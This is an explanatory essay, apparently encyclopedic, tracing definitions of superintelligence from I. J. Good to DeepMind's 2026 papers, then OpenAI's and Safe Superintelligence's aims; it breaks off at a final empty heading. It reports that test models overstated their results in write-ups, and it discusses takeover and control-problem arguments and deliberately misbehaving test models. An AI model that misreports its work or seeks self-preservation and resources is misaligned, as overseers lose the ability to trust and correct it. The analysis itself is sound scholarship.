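# Superintelligence: the term from I. J. Good's 1965 paper to 2026

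## The definition from Good in 1965 to Bostrom's 2014 book

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every cognitive field. Most people who use the word have a machine in mind, which would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that only roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, although definitions vary. An intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in machine intelligence as machines design better machines, could lead from AGI to ASI. People who expect an explosion tend to think ASI would arrive soon after AGI, while those who doubt it can accept the idea of AGI and still think ASI is far off or will never come.

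Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in which humans they compare the machine with and how far it must outperform them. The comparison class may be the median person, the best individual in each field, or a large organisation of experts. A loose definition can cover both a machine that slightly outperforms an average adult at everything and one that far outperforms every living scientist.

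### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Later authors kept returning to the statistician I. J. Good's definition, though his word was "ultraintelligent". Good had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned simple visual patterns. James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* traces the idea of an intelligence explosion largely to that work. Good himself pointed readers to three of his earlier pieces, the oldest a book review from 1951.

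Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison class is therefore the best human at each activity, and the margin is "far". His argument takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. This is true by definition.
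2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 3 is plausible. People built the first machine, so a far better designer than any of them ought to be able to improve on it. Step 4 does not follow, because "better" can mean only slightly better. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor scores 110, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before. Every machine is then better than its designer, but none of them ever reaches 120. A redesign might also take a decade rather than a week. An explosion requires gains that stay large and come quickly, and Good gave no argument for either.

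The phrase "any man" in Good's definition is also a problem, because nobody designs a computer alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, put the number of engineers behind a new chip at about 400 and the price of a modern chip factory at over $2 billion. A machine could outdo each of those engineers individually without outdoing all 400 working together, and it would still need the factory. Running 400 copies of the machine might well work, but that depends on what a copy costs, and Good expected the first machine to be extremely expensive. He guessed that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 a neuron.

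The engineer B. V. Bowden argued on British television in August 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because it is easier to produce human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build one, double the money would buy an ultraintelligent machine. Nothing in the paper supports the factor of two. The guess is still important because it implies that superintelligence is not far beyond AGI, as Bostrom and others later argued on other grounds.

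Good was less sure that the result would be welcome. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but noted that "the sign is uncertain". He also hedged in his best-known sentence, which says that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that people who quote the sentence usually leave out the proviso. The proviso matters because Good was counting on the machine to supply the method of control, so its makers would have to trust it before they had that method.

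In the paper's conclusions, Good predicted that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He thought it would probably use a very large artificial neural net, and that its instructors would teach it partly by positive and negative reinforcement. No one built such a machine by the end of the century, but his guess about neural nets has held up well.

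Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. In a 1962 book chapter, "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", he had listed problems the machines would cause, including unemployment from the efficient robots they would design, but he expected them to help with the remedies. By 1998 he seems to have changed his mind. Barrat describes a biographical note that Good wrote that year, when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society. Writing in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over. The evidence is this one note, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony and which Barrat got from Good's longtime assistant, but the wording Barrat quotes is clear enough.

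### From Vinge to Bostrom's first estimate

Good's word did not catch on. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's argument, including its proviso, but used the terms "superhuman intelligence" and "superintelligence". Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was addressing a NASA-sponsored symposium. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not followed it through. In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Five years before Good's note, he also gave much the same reason for thinking that nobody could stop the runaway. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

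Vinge's standard was looser than Good's. He required only "greater than human intelligence", without saying which humans or how much greater, and he allowed routes other than AI, such as computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

The word also circulated among transhumanists, people who hope to extend human abilities through technology. In an August 1998 *FAQ* entry on the Extropian mailing list, one of their meeting places, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". He repeated Good's line about the last invention without its proviso, though he then asked how people could make the arrival of superintelligence benefit rather than harm them. For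 these readers, superintelligence was an ambition as well as a forecast, because transhumanists, he wrote, tend to want to become superintelligences themselves.

The paper Bostrom wrote at about the same time defines superintelligence in nearly the same way, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could run on a digital computer or on cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but he held that they are not intellects, and they do badly at many things a single brain does easily, such as holding a real-time conversation. Like Good, he compared superintelligence with individuals, so a machine could meet the definition and still do less science than all the world's scientists together.

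Most of the paper concerns when computers would have the raw power of a brain. Bostrom multiplied four rough figures:

10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses per neuron × 10² signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second and treated it as close to an upper bound, because the brain seems to be highly redundant, with many neurons firing together to send one message. He took a lower figure from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who based his estimate on the retina. Engineers knew roughly how much computing a robot needs to detect edges in an image, which the retina also does. Moravec scaled that amount of computing up to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 1,000 for each neuron.

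The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Computing power was then doubling every 12 to 18 months, an observed regularity known as Moore's law, so the dates can be found by counting doublings.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | about 6 | early 2004 | early 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
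| 10¹⁷ (rounded) | about 16 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (unrounded) | a little over 17 | 2015 | about the start of 2024 | none given |

Bostrom's later pair of dates fall a year or two after those calculated from 10¹⁷, but they match those calculated from the unrounded product almost exactly. He presumably calculated them before rounding.

All this concerns only the hardware for human-level AI. For the software, Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's basic principles in fifteen years, by about 2012. He used Good's feedback loop to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, but added three reasons that do not depend on the machine being a brilliant designer. If processors doubled in speed, the same AI would think twice as fast. If one AI mastered a field, its makers could copy the skill into others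 without repeating the training. Human-level AI would also attract money. These reasons do more to close the gap in Good's argument than anything in his paper, although faster chips alone would give only a quicker mind of the same kind.

The hardware arrived roughly on time. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, past Moravec's figure, and that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. He also gave a far higher estimate, about 2 × 10¹⁹, for simulating a brain at the level of detail that the Blue Brain project was using for a small piece of cortex. The two estimates are nearly 18 doublings apart, or between 18 and 26 years of Moore's law, which is too wide a gap to date much.

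In his 1998 abstract, Bostrom offered "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century, and some readers evidently took this as a prediction. In March 2008 he added that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also make a case against. Overall, he thought the probability of superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50%.

That June Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, submitted his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Lugano. Legg (2008) called the title deliberately provocative and the topic "almost taboo" among researchers. His model of a super intelligent agent was AIXI, a mathematical construction by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI learns to act optimally in every environment where a general-purpose agent could do so, but nobody can build it because it needs infinite computing resources.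 It counts as super intelligent because of what Hutter proved about its performance across environments, without any comparison to humans.

Legg compared human brains with computers to argue that a machine more intelligent than humans is physically possible. A brain runs on about 25 watts, against 10 megawatts for a large supercomputer, and signals travel about 4 million times faster in a microchip's wires than along a nerve fibre. He granted that humans might still be unable to design such a machine. His last chapter quotes Good's argument without the proviso about docility that comes next, though he went on to warn of a possible "nightmare scenario".

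### The 2014 book and its critics

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in July 2014, has the definition that most later writers use: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". The margin is about the same as in 1998, but the comparison class is vaguer because "the best human brains" have become "humans". Bostrom had already used looser wording between the two dates, in the abstract of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which describes machines with abilities "far outstripping those of humans". Taken literally, the 2014 wording would include a machine that greatly exceeds the average person but only narrowly beats the best specialists. It is hard to believe that Bostrom meant this, given what he expected the machine to do. The phrase "domains of interest" is also new. It doesn't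 specify whose interest counts, and it presumably allows a superintelligent machine to be bad at a pastime that nobody cares about.

The book's main claim is that superintelligence would most likely follow surprisingly fast once machines reach human level, and that people would find it very hard to control. Bostrom argued that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. A machine whose only aim was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, might turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do so. Developers would therefore have to solve the control problem before the first superintelligence existed. Bostrom thought this would be surprisingly difficult because most goals go wrong when someone turns them into code.

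Bostrom's book drew an unusual public response for a work of academic philosophy. In August 2014 it ranked 17th among science titles on the *New York Times* best-seller list. That month Elon Musk agreed with it that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates said in March 2015 that he would "highly recommend" it, and Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. Miles Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, judged it seminal and complained that people kept misdescribing the views of Bostrom and his endorsers. *The Economist* found the book valuable but noted that Bostrom had to spend much of it speculating from plausible conjecture.

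Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote one of the more substantial critical reviews of Bostrom's book. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) called the first three chapters, on the routes to superhuman intelligence, the best survey of the material he had seen, but he thought the rest had serious flaws. He objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity, and he disputed Bostrom's reasoning about how AI would get from human level to far beyond it. Bostrom had said that the distance from an average person to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to a person. Davis agreed but denied that AI would therefore cover the smaller distance quickly, because scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares. He also rejected the idea that a faster machine is a smarter one,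 since a machine that runs a tenth as fast can do all the same things in ten times the time.

Davis also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that gave humans mastery of the planet. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and asked what would follow if a superintelligence were to people what an elephant is to a mouse. On control, he thought ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. He suggested that programmers could tell the machine not to do anything that a chosen set of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of, and give it an off switch it could not reach.

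The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, replied to Davis on 6 February 2015. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* mostly argues that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims, then defends the weaker versions. MIRI seems to have the stronger argument on speed. Scientist AIs that differed from human scientists only in thinking a million times faster would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years' worth in a day, so human scientists could not catch up in any practical amount of time. MIRI conceded that physical work might hold such machines back, for example if a discovery required building a new particle accelerator.

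The exchange about elephants was more even. MIRI answered that the advantages Bostrom had in mind, such as electronic speed and easy copying, have little in common with the differences between animal brains, so there is no special reason to expect the gains to be as modest as an elephant's. That is fair, but it also weakens the comparison with chimpanzees that MIRI had used a few paragraphs earlier to show how decisive an intellectual lead can be. On ethics, MIRI pointed out that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Davis has no obvious answer to this, since his proposal relies on the machine following the instruction as well as understanding it.

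MIRI also quoted a version of Good's argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that avoids the word "intelligence". Chalmers argued that if people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build still better programmers. If programming ability goes along with other reasoning abilities, those should explode too, "absent defeaters". This version is tidier than Good's but has the same gap, because it does not specify how much better the systems would be or how soon. MIRI more or less admitted this, since its list of questions that would settle the matter included whether a self-improving ability would speed up or "repeatedly stall out".

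### Tim Urban's staircase

Many people learned about superintelligence from a blog rather than from Bostrom's book. Tim Urban published *The AI Revolution* (2015) as two long illustrated posts on the site Wait But Why, the first on 22 January. Ryan, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, counted 22,000 social media shares of the first post by the day the second appeared. Knowledge at Wharton later listed Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans.

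Urban divided AI into three ascending levels. Artificial narrow intelligence, or ANI, does one kind of task, such as playing chess or planning a driving route. AGI is at least as capable as a human "across the board". ASI, in the second post on Wait But Why (2015), is "way smarter than any human, across the board". These levels made the subject clearer for readers who had thought of AI as one thing. They also made clear again whom ASI is being compared with, which Bostrom's 2014 sentence had blurred. But the AGI level covers a wide range. AGI has to match "a human" and ASI has to far exceed "any human", so a machine that outdoes most people but loses to the best of them still counts as AGI.

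Urban then drew intelligence as a staircase, with ants low down, chimpanzees higher and humans above them. In a passage that Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) reproduces, a machine only two steps above people could do things that people would never comprehend, even if the machine tried to explain them. A machine near the top would be to people as people are to ants. The picture shows that human ability is no natural ceiling, the part of Bostrom's case that newcomers find hardest to take seriously. But it also puts every mind on a single line, which suggests that a higher mind is better at everything. MIRI's reply to Davis gave a counterexample in the computers of the day, which were superhuman at chess and mental arithmetic but well below human level at most other things.

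The staircase also made the rise to superintelligence look quick. In one of Urban's scenarios, a machine becomes an ASI "170,000 times more intelligent than a human" 90 minutes after its previous breakthrough. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, published a list of corrections to the posts. He noted that only a minority of experts expected a very fast passage from AGI to ASI, and that much learning requires waiting for slow events in the world (even a one-second experiment is slow for an ASI).

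The figure of 170,000 also has no unit. Bostrom had warned against such numbers in the book. He wrote that even if someone could establish that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, people would have no idea what it could do. They would not even know whether it had the general intelligence of a normal adult, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that were very good at IQ tests.

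## What would count as superintelligence

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence in chapter 3 of his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees rather than just faster.

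The speed form is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a computer runs a copy of a human mind at 10,000 times the normal rate. In an eight-hour day, it would do 80,000 hours of thinking, equal to a forty-year career at 2,000 hours a year. A cup falling from a table would seem to take about an hour to reach the floor. The extra speed would be useful to a mathematician, but a biologist whose cells need a day to divide would wait 27 subjective years for each division.

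The distinction between speed and quality is older than the book. In his 1998 FAQ entry, Bostrom separated "weak" superintelligence, a human-like brain running faster, from "strong" superintelligence, which is also better in kind. Vinge had made almost the same distinction in 1993, and both illustrated it with a dog. No amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equal to a human's, and a faster human brain might likewise never match a strong superintelligence. Bostrom added that the distinction might not be clear-cut. One reason for doubt is that a person with unlimited time and paper could work through any computer program by hand, including that of a better mind, and reach its answers without understanding them.

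In his 1998 paper, Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. In his 2014 book he reversed this position and accepted that a large enough collective could be a superintelligence. He imagined a planet with today's technology and a million times the Earth's population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Existing organisations still don't qualify, but now only because they don't perform well enough. A collective superintelligence has to vastly outperform every current system.

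The change makes sense for machines, since a thousand copies of one program might share their memories and give a single answer, which the scientific community cannot do. But it stretches the meaning of "superintelligence", because Bostrom's crowded planet could qualify without any individual cleverer than the cleverest people who have lived on Earth.

Bostrom also claimed that each form could in time build the other two, so all three could eventually achieve the same things. He thought quality superintelligence would be the most capable until then, since it could solve problems that faster or more numerous human minds could not solve directly. His claim that each form could build the others is plausible, because people working at ordinary speed are already trying to build better minds than their own. But building them could take a long time if the work depends on chip factories and slow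 experiments.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, but people don't consider squirrels more intelligent than humans. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that year in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence is always fitted to a body, an environment and a culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

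In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

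These objections seriously weaken Urban's staircase, but they weaken Bostrom's definition much less, because it can be used to compare a machine with people one field at a time. The invented scores below illustrate the difference, with the best human in each field scoring 100.

| | Chess | Mathematics | Biology | Negotiation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human in each field | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
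| Chess engine | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Uneven system | 250 | 400 | 90 | 40 | 195 |
| System ahead everywhere | 150 | 160 | 140 | 150 | 150 |

The average absurdly ranks the chess engine first and the system that beats the best human in every field third. Comparing the scores field by field avoids this, because no other system is ahead in all of them. This comparison doesn't require weighing chess against negotiation or treating intelligence as a single quantity. Kelly is right that nobody can rank the uneven system above or below people overall, but it doesn't follow that no machine could rank above them.

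The definition still leaves a good deal vague, including the word "greatly". In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means an expected score of about ten points in eleven games, but no one knows what it would mean to negotiate 50% better than the best negotiator. In noughts and crosses, a great lead is impossible because any adult can learn to play perfectly.

"Virtually all" presumably allows for exceptions such as noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly, but it doesn't settle how many other failures are allowed. The uneven system falls short in two fields out of four. If someone counted twenty branches of mathematics separately, and the system was far ahead in each, it would fall short in only two fields out of 23 and look much more like a superintelligence, even though its abilities were the same.

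Chollet's argument is harder to dismiss, because much of it concerns whether anyone could build the system in the last row. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. This seems a weak objection to superintelligence, because most of those problems have no pattern to learn, while the real world has many patterns. His point about environments is better, since even a brilliant mind may not get far with nothing to experiment on.

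There is also a way to measure intelligence as a single quantity without pretending that all tasks are alike. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defined an agent's intelligence as its performance summed over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, which includes the rule by which it rewards the agent. One might be a game of chess and another a maze.
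- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that stops at 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on some chosen reference machine. This is its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is therefore a weight that favours simple environments. One with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

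The measure also avoids the no free lunch theorem because its weights favour worlds with simple rules. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest possible score by construction. The formula does not refer to humans, so no one can tell from a score alone where superintelligence begins.

The main objection is that an agent's score depends on the choice of reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, though the difference can't exceed the length of a translator between the two. That difference matters here, although theorists often treat it as a negligible constant, because a translator of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer can run, even one that always presses the same button, some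 reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

So the measure cannot rank two real systems until someone justifies a choice of machine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still uses it, but mainly for the idea that intelligence is a continuum without sharp thresholds. Legg and Hutter are among the Google DeepMind paper's fourteen authors. The paper accepts that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that agents with similar scores may be good at very different things. It suggests that one could count only tasks of "current and future human interest", though the measure would then lose many of AIXI's guarantees. This restriction would bring the measure back to something like Bostrom's "domains of interest".

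### Where AGI ends

Google DeepMind researchers have put the start of superintelligence in two quite different places. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), rated systems on generality and on performance. Their performance scale has five levels above "no AI":

1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
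3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
4. Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
5. Superhuman: better than all humans.

A narrow system can reach the top level in its own field, as the protein-structure program AlphaFold did, but only a general system at that level counts as ASI. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI and found no general system that had reached the competent level. Their top level sets no minimum margin, so a machine that narrowly beat the best human at each task would count, whereas Good and Bostrom both required a larger margin.

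*From AGI to ASI*, first posted in June 2026, sets a much higher threshold. It describes AGI as "roughly as intelligent as a single human" and equates this with the competent level in the 2023 scale, but the two don't quite match. The competent level compares the machine with the median skilled adult, so a machine that matched the average heart surgeon, the average tax lawyer and the average translator of Korean would already know far more than any single person. Genewein and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks.

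To count as ASI, they say, a machine must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using only the technology and culture of 2010. It should also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The summary later in the paper loosens this to thousands of experts working for years. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because a group with unlimited technology could always build an ASI and let it solve the problem.

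To meet DeepMind's standard, a machine would have to accomplish more within a year than 20,000 experts would in a decade, which is 200,000 years of work. A human mind running nonstop at 10,000 times normal speed would fit about 44,000 working years into that year. It would lose no time to meetings, and some problems need one long train of thought more than they need many people. Still, on hours alone, such a mind could fall short of DeepMind's standard even though it plainly meets Bostrom's description of speed superintelligence.

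The bar also leaves a wide gap above AGI. Genewein and colleagues say a machine at expert level in a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, falling between their two definitions. They considered and rejected a different standard, under which an ASI would perform no better with the help of a large group of humans than alone. They rejected it partly because it might be much harder to meet and partly because it invites people to conclude that humans would be obsolete. In their view, people would still have to put such a machine to uses they find worthwhile.

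Genewein and colleagues also ask whether enough copies of an AGI would amount to an ASI. Suppose individual models stop improving at human level, and the first AGI is so expensive that its owners can run only 1,000 copies. They estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware spending, chip improvements and software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, after five years the owners could run 100 million copies, or a million copies at a hundred times the speed. They think it would be hard to deny that scaling to millions or billions of much faster copies is the step from AGI to ASI.

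That seems right for work that divides into parts, such as testing a million candidate drugs in simulation, but it is less obvious for work that doesn't. In 1999 more than 50,000 people, advised by strong young players, voted on moves in an internet chess game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and lost. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots. But copies can exchange information far faster than people can, and a manager that is itself an AGI could in effect talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues list as an open question which tasks groups can do better than their members.

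*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay the DeepMind Institute published in November, lists four routes to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors. The essay describes the study of what lies beyond AGI as moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research.

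Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who says that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI. One example involves a test that Hassabis favours, which is whether an AI with only the information that Einstein had could have come up with general relativity. Almost every human who has ever lived would fail this test. *From AGI to ASI* presents it as a test for ASI, but *The Free Press Journal* (October 2026), in "'It's Soon'", reported it as Hassabis's test for AGI.

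### The AI of late 2026

The leading systems of late 2026 most resemble the uneven row of the table. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI, Claude, had found ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, so on this problem Claude surpassed the best individual humans by any reasonable margin.

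It is harder to say whether Claude passed DeepMind's test on that one problem, because no one has had tens of thousands of coordinated experts work on it for a decade. Alpöge also guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). To that extent, the proof is evidence about a mathematician and a machine working together, while the definitions concern a machine working alone.

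Models did much less well at AI research. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already encountered the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

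A system might fail once and still meet the "virtually all" standard, but this failure is in the design of better machines, the field that Good's argument depends on. The failure does not show that the models fall short of AGI, because the human method came from leading researchers, and a median AI researcher might have done no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other results are just as mixed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) collects the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Such percentages don't show how far the model is from human performance unless there are human scores to compare them with. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, has a human baseline, and Astra needed fewer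 actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But Astra's overall score was 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The comparison with humans therefore depends partly on how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the machine.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of several. It was writing about an OpenAI mathematics result that came from a stronger internal model, not Astra, but the warning applies equally to a list that combines Claude's proof with Astra's puzzle scores. A superintelligence would need all of these abilities in one system, even if that system were a large collective.

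Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster. That would make it something like a speed superintelligence for the tasks he gave it, though he also found that it lacked a creative spark. He said this two months before the Riemann proof, which is hard to describe as ordinary human work done quickly. None of these systems has yet shown the great lead in virtually all fields that Bostrom's definition requires.

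It may not be obvious when a system counts as superintelligent. Nobody can run DeepMind's contest, because it would require tens of thousands of experts to work for ten years and to forget everything they had learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues note that no existing benchmark measures superhuman ability in general, rather than at particular tasks such as chess. They add that people who gave an ASI only mundane work would certainly not recognise it as superintelligent.

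## Superintelligence as the goal of AI companies

### OpenAI and the Superalignment team

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out its position in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). In it, chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever described superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

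In one way, this forecast sets a lower bar than Bostrom's definition, since "most" domains is fewer than virtually all and "exceed" doesn't specify by how much. The comparison with a corporation is a separate test that measures quantity of work rather than skill. A company might pass that test by running a million copies of a competent system, but the system would also have to exceed experts to fulfill the forecast.

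The three executives suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. They also wanted an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They supported building superintelligence despite the risk to human existence because they thought it would make the world much better and that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

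Six weeks later OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling such systems, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, but once raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, this training rewards answers that merely look good. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever proposed building an automated researcher of roughly human level, then running it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align its successors. Other AI systems would help people evaluate its work, and the team would deliberately train some models to misbehave to check whether its methods detected the misbehavior.

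The plan partly resembles Good's hope that the first ultraintelligent machine would explain how to control it. But OpenAI meant to ask a machine of about human ability, whose work people might still be able to check. In a footnote, the team wrote that it chose "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress "a much higher capability level".

OpenAI gave the team four years, until July 2027, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team lasted ten months. According to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that it never got close to 20% and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. One of them said that OpenAI never explained whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. They spoke anonymously, but Leike complained publicly about the shortage when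 he resigned in May 2024, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said that it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), and Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

Kahn describes superintelligence as a system smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI's announcement describes it only as "much smarter than us", which is a much lower standard if "us" means individual people.

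### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Sutskever left OpenAI the same week as Leike. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. They called it the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and planned to sell nothing before then. In their founding statement they argued that product cycles would therefore not distract them and that safety work would be protected from short-term commercial pressure. Leike had made much the same complaint about commercial pressure at OpenAI. The founders promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but did not define superintelligence or explain how anyone would know that safety was ahead.

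Investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, the second time at a valuation of $32 billion. Meta then tried to buy the company. Ilya Sutskever refused, Daniel Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

By November 2025 he was less attached to the original plan. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw merit in staying out of the market's "rat race", but that SSI might release something earlier because superintelligence might take a long time and because it would be valuable for the world to see powerful AI at work. The second reason is a substantial concession, because OpenAI had long defended gradual releases on much the same grounds.

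In that interview Sutskever also compared the system he was trying to build to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little at first but can learn any job. Companies would put copies to work across the economy, and the copies would pool what they learned. At first such a system would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which is based on performance, because it could not yet outperform a good plumber or tax lawyer. After a few years of pooling, the copies might well qualify as a collective superintelligence, and Sutskever thought this could happen without the system redesigning itself. That would be a route to superintelligence that does not require the intelligence explosion in Good's argument.

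### OpenAI after AGI

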